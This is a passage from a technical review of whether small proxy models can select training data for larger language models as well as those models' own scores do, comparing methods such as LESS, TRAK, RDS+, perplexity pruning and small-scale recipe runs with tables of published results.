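Xia and colleagues varied the scoring model while keeping Llama-2-7B as the target. The table gives the average result over the three tasks.

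| Source of the scores | Average |
|---|---|
| None (random 5%) | 46.0 |
| Untuned Llama-2-7B | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the pool, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on 5%, four checkpoints | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25%, four checkpoints | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on the whole pool, four checkpoints | 50.5 |

Selecting data with scores from the untuned model was barely better than selecting at random. A warm-up on the whole pool beat random selection by 4.5 points, and the standard warm-up on 5% of the pool beat it by 3.3. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been tuned extensively on other instructions, did no better than the untuned model. This suggests that the scoring model needs some training on the pool.

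However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of warm-up. The untuned and chat models supplied one set of gradients instead of four, and these were plain gradients because no Adam history was available. With a single warm-up checkpoint, the advantage over the untuned model shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.6. In a separate test with a warm-up on the whole pool, plain gradients gave a score of 49.7 and Adam updates gave 50.5. If these effects add up, the warm-up's change to the parameters accounts for less than a point of the advantage.

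An untuned model may be adequate for other scores even if it is a poor choice for LESS. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for example, untuned GPT-2 was adequate for TRAK.

### Borrowing another model's scores

Xia and colleagues also used Llama-2-7B's scores to choose data for Llama-2-13B and for Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer.

| Target model and task | Random 5% | Llama-2-7B's scores | Target's own scores |
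|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The borrowed scores beat random selection in all six cases and the target model's own scores in three. The largest difference, on TyDiQA with Llama-2-13B, is well outside the spread over three seeds (standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.3), but the difference with Mistral on the same task is not.

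Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that inner products between gradients are roughly equal in the two models. The results are compatible with that but could also occur without it, since quite different selections can train equally good models. Beating random selection is also weak evidence that the fine-tuning was worthwhile. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B scored higher on MMLU without any fine-tuning (55.3 and 62.4) than after training on any of these selections.

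A test with much smaller scoring models had less consistent results. It used the Pythia family, TyDiQA and a single seed.

| Target model | Random 5% | Chosen by Pythia-14M | Chosen by Pythia-410M | Chosen by Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

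Pythia-14M scores zero on TyDiQA even after fine-tuning, yet the data it selected surprisingly helped Pythia-12B. But the gain is small and the results are evidently noisy, since random data left Pythia-12B worse than before fine-tuning (17.4). Pythia-1B was a much better selector for the larger Pythia models. None of the three selectors was useful for Llama-2-7B, which reached 56.2 after fine-tuning on data selected with its own scores. Data selected by Pythia-14M left Llama-2-7B four points worse than random data did.

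Size alone does not explain that failure. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer scoring models and five target tasks, again training Llama-2-7B. Pythia-160M was no better than random selection on several tasks, but two slightly smaller models, SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M, matched or beat random selection on all five. When the selections were large, small scoring models did better than Llama-2-7B itself on three of the five tasks. More pretraining did not reliably make a model better at selecting data. SmolLM2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM on 600 billion, but each was ahead on some tasks.

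### Rankings from small OPT models

None of these experiments compares the rankings themselves. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, do so for a score called the learning percentage. They fine-tune a model for three epochs and record each example's perplexity, P, before training and after each epoch:

LP = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − P₃)

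If perplexity falls from 20 to 10 in the first epoch and to 5 by the end, the score is 0.67. If it falls only to 17 in the first epoch before reaching 5, the score is 0.2. A low score means the model learned the example late, which the method treats as a sign of difficulty. The method groups similar examples into clusters and keeps the lowest-scoring examples from each one to preserve variety.

Mekala and colleagues compared rankings by Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The table compares smaller OPT models with OPT-13B on two instruction datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and Dolly (15,000).

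| Scoring model | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.52 means that the smallest model ranks 76% of pairs in the same order as OPT-13B, and a correlation of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same rankings. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a Kendall correlation of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71.

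Mekala and colleagues then trained OPT-13B on each model's selection from Alpaca. They used GPT-3.5 to compare each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of OPT-13B trained on the full dataset. Using OPT-350M's selections instead of OPT-13B's own lowered the average win rate by only 1.4 points. In a similar test, Llama-2-13B's win rate was four points higher with the 10% of Alpaca selected by Llama-2-7B than with its own selection. A single win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

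The score can also be computed from the first epoch alone, as (P₀ − P₁)/P₀. For OPT-13B on Alpaca, this early score had a Kendall correlation of 0.61 with the full score, the same as between OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B. Stopping after one epoch of three therefore changed the ranking about as much as using a model a tenth of the size. The selected data was still about as good. When Llama-2-13B trained on 10% of Alpaca, the win rates were 54.0% with the early score and 54.3% with the full one.

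### Why a rough ranking can be good enough

A Kendall correlation of 0.52 between the small and large models' scores can be enough to keep most of the benefit of data selection. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, this implies an ordinary correlation of about 0.73. On the large model's scores, its own top 10% of examples would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the small model's top 10% would average 1.28 (0.73 × 1.75). If the benefit of training is proportional to the large model's score, selecting with the small model would keep 73% of the gain over random selection. Selecting with Llama-2-13B's own LESS scores gained about 1.9 points over random selection, so losing 27% would reduce the gain by about half a point, which is hard to detect with only three seeds.

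The benefit may also level off near the top of the ranking. Nayak and colleagues used LESS scores to rank about 198,000 examples by similarity to the target task, then split the ranking into ten bands and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. The loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest, and task results mostly worsened. When they split the closest band into ten again, the loss still followed the finer ranking, but task results were similar. A proxy model that only places examples in the right tenth of the pool may therefore choose data as well as one that ranks them precisely.

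The target model's own scores are an imperfect guide too. LESS selects data to lower the loss on a few examples of the target task, but a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. In the closest band, data chosen by a general-purpose text-embedding model gave better results than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. A ranking from another model can therefore differ from the target model's own without being worse for the task. This makes the TyDiQA results above less surprising, especially with a reference set of nine examples.

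Mekala and colleagues found that the small and large models' selections overlapped less when they made up a smaller share of the data. For these smaller selections, the researchers recommend a scoring model with at least 2.7 billion parameters. The ranking must also contain some information, because training on the third of the data with the highest learning percentages, the supposedly easy examples, was worse than training on a random third.

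### Smaller selectors for newer models

The target models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested four later ones in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*. They used TracIn to select 5% of Dolly, and compared scores from the target model, a smaller model from the same family, and a compressed copy of the target with 30% of the parameters removed. The averages again cover MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA.

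| Target model | Own scores | Smaller family member | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 48.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 47.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 65.32 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 61.62 |

Selecting data with the smaller models in the family lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.2 points, mostly on TyDiQA. On MMLU the difference was at most 0.4 points, possibly only because Dolly contains little that helps with exam questions. The main comparison does not include random selection, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of selection remained.

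The compressed copies did better because Chen and colleagues built them to preserve influence. In a small test network, ordinary compression degraded the influence ranking much faster than the loss, which barely changed. Their method prioritizes the parts of each weight matrix that most affect the gradients, then trains the copy to match the target's gradients and predictions. In three model families, selecting data with the compressed copy's scores worked better than using the target's own scores. Building a copy of Llama 3.2 3B and scoring with it also took less time, 43 to 51 minutes compared with about 90 minutes for scoring with the full model.

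### Larger pools and simpler scores

A proxy can reproduce the target model's gradient scores well and still choose worse data than a simpler method. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS with RDS+, which needs no gradients. RDS+ runs the untuned model over each example, averages the vectors in its last hidden layer with more weight on later tokens, and ranks examples by cosine similarity to the target examples. For each of seven tasks, the researchers selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained Llama-2-7B on them. The average result was 46.4 with RDS+, 44.2 with LESS, and 40.9 and 42.2 with two kinds of random selection.

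Most of the gap between RDS+ and LESS came from one coding test, on which RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. The gap averaged about half a point over the other six tasks, and LESS was clearly better on TyDiQA. When the pool grew to 5.8 million examples, RDS+ improved to 50.5. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on that pool because computing its gradient scores would have taken too much compute, so their study does not show that those scores would have led to worse data.

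Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from LESS on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. They tested it in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace model behaviour to training data, by selecting data from the pool behind Tulu 3, an openly documented instruction-tuned model.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
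| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |

Here the scoring model was the target model after a warm-up, so a difference in model size cannot explain the result. The rule for selecting examples from their scores may explain part of it. Jiao and colleagues kept the examples with the highest scores, as the original LESS does. Nayak and colleagues found that taking the best match for each target example in turn usually worked better. With that rule and Llama-2-7B, LESS outperformed RDS+ on three of five tasks. But Ivison and colleagues also selected matches for each target example in turn, and RDS+ still did better on average.

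The pool and the target model also matter. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and text embeddings matched or beat LESS on task results. With newer target models, LESS scores still predicted the loss on the target examples but predicted task results less consistently. In some cases, no selection improved on the model without fine-tuning.

Unlike LESS, RDS+ works with scores from the untuned checkpoint. It can also use smaller models, even from other families, although Ivison and colleagues found that these did not select quite as well. An earlier version, which used only the last token's vector, averaged 42.8 in tests by Xia and colleagues, below random selection. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a variant that beat RDS+ by 1.4 to 1.5 points when selecting 70,000 or 100,000 examples from 2 million.

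### Problems for reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. The model samples several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Gradient similarity carries over if the loss weights each answer by how far its reward exceeds the average:

Lₚ(θ) = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄) ℓⱼ(θ)

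Here ℓⱼ is the loss on answer j to problem p, Rⱼ is its reward, and R̄ is the average reward. *GradAlign* (2026) ranks problems by how well the gradient of this loss aligns with the gradient on a small validation set. *LESSER* (2026) replaces the full gradient with the output layer's gradient.

With either version, a problem scores zero if all the sampled answers get the same reward. If the model samples eight answers and each has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, the rewards are all equal less than 1% of the time, but at 95%, all eight answers are correct 66% of the time. As the model improves, a hard problem can therefore rise in the ranking and then fall again, even if its gradient direction stays the same. An early score of zero may only mean that the problem is still too hard for the model.

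Several methods allow for such changes. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) divides training into stages and, at each stage, selects the problems with the highest estimated influence on the current checkpoint. It estimates influence without sampling new answers, which reduces the compute needed for rescoring. *LearnAlign* (2025) weights gradient alignment by an estimate of how much the model can still learn from a problem.

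A score computed before fine-tuning can still be useful. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a single pass through the frozen base model to measure how strongly each problem engaged 46 attention heads that matter for reasoning. They expected strong engagement to mark good training problems. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the tenth of problems with the lowest engagement beat training on a random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks. The highest tenth gained less and was indistinguishable from the middle. They therefore needed training runs to find out which end of the ranking to keep.

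## Does a small model score individual examples as a large one would?

The fine-tuning proxies in the last section started from pretrained parameters, so even the smallest had already learned some language before scoring any examples. Proxies for pretraining and image classification usually start from random parameters, and a small one may never learn some of what the target model learns.

### Losses that rise and fall together

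Influence scores from a small model can predict a large model's behaviour only if changes in the training data affect both models' losses in similar ways. To test whether they do, Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six were ordinary collections: a broad mixture, Wikipedia, books, two sets of academic papers, and Markdown files. The researchers used selection methods to draw the other four from C4, and one of these deliberately contained the text that a method rated most harmful.

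They measured each model's loss on six test sets: C4, LAMBADA, the Pile (a collection of text from many sources), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), SQuAD (answering questions about Wikipedia excerpts) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). They trained each model on a number of tokens proportional to its parameter count. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the smallest model, which was 19 times smaller than the largest, used about 370 times less compute.

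Across the ten datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter proxy correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter target. The proxy used 175 times less compute than the target, although an appendix describes it as an 82-million-parameter model that used 85 times less. The 40-million-parameter proxy's losses tracked the target's on four test sets but were much less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

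Some proxies did no better than random guessing on HellaSwag and COPA (a test of cause and effect), yet their losses still correlated highly with the target's. This is possible because loss can change when accuracy does not. For example, if better data raises the probability of the right answer among four options from 0.20 to 0.24, the model may still choose a wrong answer, but its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.43.

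These correlations say less about single examples than they seem to. A book collection and a set of Markdown files differ enormously, and large differences are easy to detect. Suppose that the datasets' effects on the target's loss have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the proxy reproduces those effects with an unrelated error of 0.1. The correlation is then

0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.98

If the candidate datasets are more alike and their effects have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same proxy with the same error has a correlation of 0.45. Removing one passage from a large corpus has a far smaller effect. Ten datasets also give an imprecise estimate of the correlation. Under the usual assumptions, a measured value of 0.9 across ten points is compatible with a true value between about 0.62 and 0.98.

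The proxy's training settings can also affect how well it ranks whole datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that proxies' rankings match those of larger models more closely when the proxies are trained at tiny learning rates.

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the losses of small and large models on individual test questions. The losses agreed closely on most HellaSwag questions but on fewer SQuAD questions. The correlation for a test set's average loss can therefore be high even when the small model poorly predicts the large model's loss on some questions. This matters for influence scores because methods such as TRAK compute a separate set of scores for each test example before averaging them.

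An experiment on CIFAR-10 used changes closer to those made in data pruning. The researchers picked four test images at random and altered the training set in different ways for each. In some versions they removed up to 10% of the training images, choosing those with the highest or lowest estimated influence on the test image or those most or least similar to it. In others they removed up to three quarters of the images in the test image's class. They trained eight small and eight large networks on each version and averaged the results for each size. Although the large networks had 64 times as many parameters, their margin on the test image (how strongly they favoured the correct class) had a roughly linear relationship with the small networks' margin across the versions. Four test images are too few to show how often this holds.

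### Influence scores from narrow networks

The same researchers then tested TRAK scores computed with ResNet-18 networks of different widths, training eight networks at each width. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure how well the scores from each width predicted the widest network's outputs after retraining on random subsets of the training data. This tests effect prediction, the second of the three standards for judging a score.

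On ImageNet, the LDS stayed between 0.19 and 0.21, even for proxies that Khaddaj and colleagues describe as 1,000 times smaller than the target. The parameter counts they list, about 240,000 and 181 million, give a ratio of roughly 750. On CIFAR-10, where the largest network had 714 million parameters, the LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller.

Conditions in this experiment favoured the proxies, which had the same layers as the target and differed only in width. The researchers also used μP, which adjusts a network so that the same training settings work at every width. The scores came from checkpoints in the last third of training on CIFAR-10 and the last half on ImageNet, so the result applies to small networks late in their own training. A small network scored after one epoch would have error from both its size and the early checkpoint, and this experiment measured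 only the error from size.

Khaddaj and colleagues also had to change TRAK to make it work across sizes. Many of their models gave the correct labels such high probability that the factor Q in the standard formula came out as zero for some training examples. This made those examples' scores zero too and greatly reduced the LDS. Dropping Q did no harm and often helped, whereas Park and colleagues had found in the ablation described earlier that dropping it did harm. A term that helps with one model can evidently hurt with another that fits its training data more closely, so part of the disagreement between small and large models' scores may come from the formula.

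An LDS of 0.21 is low for a method meant to predict the effect of data, and the LDS is low for every network in the comparison, including the target. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current estimators and the randomness of training, and they acknowledge that better estimators might behave differently across sizes. TRAK may be capturing mostly coarse relationships, such as resemblance between images of the same class, which a narrow network can detect as well as a wide one. If a future method also captured finer relationships that only the large network learns, small proxies might do much worse than the large network.

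Similar LDS values also don't imply similar scores. If one set of predictions has a correlation of 0.21 with the truth and another has 0.19, the correlation between the two sets can be anywhere from

0.21 × 0.19 − √((1 − 0.21²)(1 − 0.19²)) = −0.92

to almost 1. Two models could therefore be equally good at predicting the effects of data while ranking the examples quite differently. The pictures that Khaddaj and colleagues show make an extreme disagreement unlikely here. For a given test image, networks of different widths often picked out the same training images as most helpful and most harmful, and the others tended to look alike.

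### Choosing pretraining data with a smaller model

The third standard is whether the scores help train a better model. The evidence comes from DsDm (dataset selection with datamodels), a selection method introduced by Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024). It is designed to find the subset of size k that gives the lowest loss on a target task after training. Doing this directly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so they use TRAK to estimate the loss instead.

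For each example in the target task, TRAK gives every training passage a weight, which estimates how much including that passage changes the loss on the target example. Averaging over the n target examples gives passage i a single weight:

wᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ τᵢ(z′ⱼ)

The estimated loss after training on a subset S is then the sum of wᵢ over the passages in S, up to a constant. Each passage contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the subset, so the best subset is the k passages with the lowest weights. This makes the search trivial, but the method ignores redundancy, so it would select two near-identical passages if both had low weights.

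Engstrom and colleagues first used the method with scoring and final models of the same size, 125 million parameters. They scored 217 million passages from C4 and trained new models on the selections. On four target tasks, the new models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with ten times the compute. Low rankings were informative too, since training on the passages ranked worst for SQuAD gave worse results than random selection.

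The selected text often looked nothing like the task. For SQuAD, it included a dictionary entry and an advertisement containing a question. Two methods that choose text that resembles the target did not consistently beat random selection, even though their selections looked more like SQuAD. The small models' scores therefore contained information about training that surface similarity did not provide.

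To test transfer, Engstrom and colleagues computed scores with four 125-million-parameter models, using LAMBADA, SQuAD and quiz questions from the television programme *Jeopardy!* as combined targets. They trained larger models on the selected data and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with three benchmarks in each category.

| Category | 1.3B, random data | 1.3B, selected data | 1.8B, random data, twice the compute |
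|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

Selecting data with a model a tenth of the size helped about as much as doubling the training compute. Almost all of the gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to the SQuAD and *Jeopardy!* targets. The other three categories changed by less than a point. Scores from small models may transfer well when the targets are chosen well, but they can't help with abilities that the targets leave out.

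Engstrom and colleagues did not compute scores with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so their results don't show how much of the possible benefit the small proxies achieved. Khaddaj and colleagues made that comparison at a smaller scale. They scored 80 million passages with models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, then trained a 760-million-parameter target on the best 9% or so according to each scoring model. They did this separately for SQuAD and LAMBADA.

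All three proxies selected data that greatly outperformed random data. The benefit began to decline only when the proxy used about four times less training compute than the target. That is roughly the gap between the 350- and 760-million-parameter models, while the 125-million-parameter model used 34 times less. These results cover only three proxy sizes and two tasks, so the point where the decline starts is uncertain. The factor of four may also not apply to a target of 70 billion parameters, because the benefit may depend on the proxy's own ability rather than its size relative to the target.

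The decline came earlier in this test than in the ImageNet one, where proxies hundreds of times smaller lost little. The two are hard to compare because they differ in both data (text and images) and measure (accuracy after selection and correlation over random subsets). Selecting the top 9% depends on the extreme of the ranking, whereas a random half of the data includes passages from every part of it. A proxy could therefore predict the losses of random subsets well and still make serious mistakes at the top of the ranking.

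Scoring the examples also takes far more compute than training the proxy. By Khaddaj and colleagues' accounting, training one 125-million-parameter proxy took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, but computing and compressing its gradients for all 80 million passages took 4.3 × 10²⁰. That is about six times the compute needed to train the 760-million-parameter target once, and they used three proxies of each size, so selection saved no compute for a target of that size. Training an 8-billion-parameter target would take 7.9 × 10²¹ operations, and the same scores from one proxy would add about 5%. Small proxies therefore become worthwhile for much larger targets, but these experiments did not test such a large gap in size between proxy and target.

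### What larger models find influential

The passages each model ranks highest give a rough idea of what affects the scores. Khaddaj and colleagues print excerpts ranked as most helpful for SQuAD, and the first from each size of model contains questions and answers: a transcript, a quiz and a page about city government. A longer list of random excerpts from the top of each ranking is much harder to interpret. It includes product descriptions, news reports and parliamentary rules, and a reader could not easily tell which model ranked which excerpts highly.

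Differences with model size are clearer over a wider range. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The most influential training passages for the smallest model often shared particular words or phrases with the text they influenced, while those for the largest were more often related to it in theme, even when the wording was different. Influence between languages also grew with size, so an English passage had more effect on how a large model handled a translated version of the text.

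If this pattern is general, a small proxy would undervalue passages that teach an idea in different words or in another language. The largest model in Khaddaj and colleagues' language experiments had 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest model in the 2023 work. Their small proxies may therefore have done well because all the models were still small enough to rely mainly on wording. However, the 2023 work traced the sources of particular model outputs and did not train new models on the influential passages, so it does not show how much worse a model would perform if its training data were selected using a small model's scores.

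### Reducible loss from a small network

Scores based on loss avoid much of this trouble, because they require only that the small and large models have high loss on the same examples. The reducible loss described earlier is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a model trained on held-out data. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of that work, used a small network to select the entire sequence of training batches for a larger one.

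The small network trains first, on batches selected by reducible loss, and the images used at each step are recorded. The large network then trains on the recorded batches in the same order. The order matters because an image that a finished network has already learnt may still be useful to one halfway through training. At each step, the large network has seen the same images as the small one had, so the next images useful to one are more likely to be useful to the other.

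Mindermann and colleagues contrast this with selection via proxy, a method that Coleman and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses a fixed small model to find informative examples for a larger one. The method was designed for active learning, where a program chooses examples before anyone has labelled them. A fixed model saves more compute because it isn't trained further during selection, but its scores can't adjust as the large model learns.

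They tested two pairs of networks:

| Dataset | Small network | Large network | Difference in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMNIST (handwritten digits) | 3 layers, 128 hidden units | 3 layers, 512 hidden units | 7 times |
| CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 | simple 1990s-style convolutional network | ResNet-18 | 29 times |

In every case the large network learned faster from the recorded sequence than from random batches. The rank correlation between the two networks' reducible losses was always positive, and it was high for the digits, where both networks had the same design. Two networks can rank the images identically even if one is much better, because the ranking doesn't change when the larger network's loss is lower by the same amount on every image.

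Part of the agreement comes from how the score works. Both scores subtract the same held-out loss from the network's own loss, so an image with a high held-out loss gets a lower score from both. Even if the two networks' losses and the held-out loss were all unrelated and varied equally, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.5. Training both networks on the same images in the same order raises the agreement further. A positive correlation here is therefore weaker evidence than the same value for two independently trained models, although it does describe the method as people would use it.

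For independently trained models, the best evidence is Mekala and colleagues' comparison of OPT models, described in the previous section. Those models were all pretrained on similar text, which presumably helped their rankings agree.

### Perplexity from small and large scorers

Perplexity requires no gradients or reference set, so developers can use scorers of almost any size. Marion and colleagues pruned the same web text with scorers ranging from 124 million to 52 billion parameters, then trained 124-million-parameter models on what remained. When they kept the middle or the top of the ranking, larger scorers led to better models. The best model trained on data selected by the 52-billion-parameter scorer had a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best model trained on data selected by the smallest scorer.

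Selecting data with a scorer about 400 times larger than the target worked better than using the smallest scorer, even though the smallest was the same size as the target and should have ranked examples most like it. For perplexity, then, agreement with the target's scores is a poor measure of how useful a scorer's scores are.

A possible reason is that a small model gives text a high perplexity for several different reasons, which the score does not distinguish. Suppose it gives a perplexity of 45 to a clear explanation of an unfamiliar subject and 50 to a garbled list of keywords. The two rank close together, so any cut-off will probably keep both or drop both. A large model that has learned the subject might give the explanation 15 and the list 48, which puts the explanation in the middle of the ranking and leaves the list near the top.

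However, Marion and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate size, because the larger scorers were models that the company Cohere had trained on far bigger datasets. A scorer's training data can matter even at a fixed size. In a separate test of two scorers with 124 million parameters, the one trained on Wikipedia selected better text than the one trained on general web text, and the best resulting models differed by 0.69%.

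For the strongest scorers, the middle of the ranking was the best part to keep, but the best amount to keep depended on the scorer. With the scorers of 13 and 52 billion parameters, keeping the middle 30% or 50% of the text beat keeping the middle 70%. With the two 124-million-parameter scorers in the Wikipedia test, 70% was best. Weaker scorers make more mistakes near the cut-off, so it makes sense to discard less text when using them. Keeping the lowest-perplexity text worked badly with every scorer, and worse with large ones.

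They also scored text with early checkpoints of the 124-million-parameter model. After 250 steps, or 14% of one pass through the data, it made little difference which part of the ranking they kept, so the scores evidently contained little information. After 1,000 steps, or 55% of a pass, the results resembled those from fully trained scorers: keeping the middle of the ranking worked best and keeping the bottom worked worst. A short training run was enough to make perplexity usable, but not to match a much larger scorer.

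Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter target model on the text that the 52-billion-parameter scorer ranked in the middle. The target model improved by up to 1.5% over training on all the text. The scorer was still much larger than the target, so the experiment didn't test whether a small scorer can select data for a large model.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, trained a scorer with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens and used it to prune data for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They tried selecting text from the low, middle and high bands of its ranking on both the Pile and Dolma, and the best setting for each kept half of the text. The table gives average accuracy on 33 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

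| Target and dataset | Band kept | No pruning | Pruned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, Pile | high | 13.73 | 15.62 | 1.89 |
| 3B, Pile | high | 18.63 | 20.67 | 2.04 |
| 1B, Dolma | middle | 13.84 | 15.35 | 1.51 |
| 3B, Dolma | middle | 19.20 | 19.79 | 0.59 |

A small scorer can thus choose useful data for a model 24 times its size. Ankner and colleagues used only one size of scorer, so it is unknown whether a larger one would have done better. The gains were uneven, and pruning lowered the score on symbolic problem solving in all four cases, for example from 4.88 to 2.91 for the larger model on the Pile.

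The best perplexity band differed between datasets even with a scorer of the same size and design. General web pages make up about 16% of the Pile and 81% of Dolma. A plausible explanation is that high-perplexity text in the Pile is often specialised writing, while more of it in Dolma is junk. Moving a pruning rule from one collection to another could therefore hurt results more than replacing a large scorer with a small one. Ankner and colleagues warn that the best method for one collection may even make results worse on another.

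Ankner and colleagues also found that pruning could raise a model's perplexity on a test set and still improve its accuracy on tasks. This is plausible, since a test set drawn from unpruned text contains the kinds of passages that pruning removes. The finding casts some doubt on Marion and colleagues' ranking of scorers, which relied mainly on test perplexity, because a scorer that looks worse by that measure may not be worse for the tasks people care about. When Marion and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on six language tasks, no single pruning method was consistently best.

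The gain on Dolma fell from 1.51 points for the 1-billion-parameter target to 0.59 for the 3-billion-parameter one. This could be because a small scorer works less well as the size gap widens, or because the larger model trained for longer. Ankner and colleagues scaled the amount of data with model size, so the larger model trained on about three times as many tokens. When they trained the smaller model for five times as long as usual with the same scorer, the gain on Dolma fell from 1.51 to 0.84, while the gain on the Pile barely changed, from 1.89 to 1.74. Longer training alone could therefore account for much of the decline on Dolma, even if the small scorer ranked the text equally well for both models.

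## Do small training runs pick the same dataset as large ones?

Many developers choose pretraining data by comparing whole data recipes rather than scoring single examples. They train a small model on each recipe, test the models on benchmarks, and use the best recipe for the large model. These runs measure the combined effect of a recipe's texts, including redundancy and interactions that scores for single examples miss. But the large model may do best with a different recipe, because it may differ from the small one in what it can learn and in how it is best trained.

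### Twenty-five recipes at fourteen sizes

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 language models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The recipes start from collections such as C4, Dolma, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM. Some leave out a source, such as code or Reddit, some mix two collections, and others use stricter quality filters. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but below 1 billion parameters they stopped the second and third seeds early to save compute.

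The researchers ranked the recipes by the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter target models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the three seeds. They then compared the recipes in pairs and checked how often smaller models produced the same winner.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so each run at this size used about 2% of the compute of a target run. Testing all 25 recipes this way takes a little over half the compute of one target run.

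Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. Early checkpoints of larger models were not clearly better or worse at ranking whole recipes than finished small models that used the same compute. For example, a model twice the size, stopped a quarter of the way through training, uses the same compute as the finished smaller model and ranks the recipes about as well.

### What 80% leaves open

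Getting 80% of 300 pairs right leaves 60 wrong and corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.6, about the same as the correlation between OPT-1.3B's and OPT-13B's rankings of fine-tuning examples. How much the 60 errors matter depends on which pairs are wrong.

Many probably involve recipes with nearly equal accuracy. The best and worst recipes differ by 7.6 points of average accuracy, so neighbours in the ranking are about 0.3 points apart on average. For some recipes, the target models' accuracy on a single benchmark had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds. If every recipe were that noisy and the noise were independent across the ten benchmarks, the difference between two recipes' three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the target ranking itself would have some neighbours in the wrong order.

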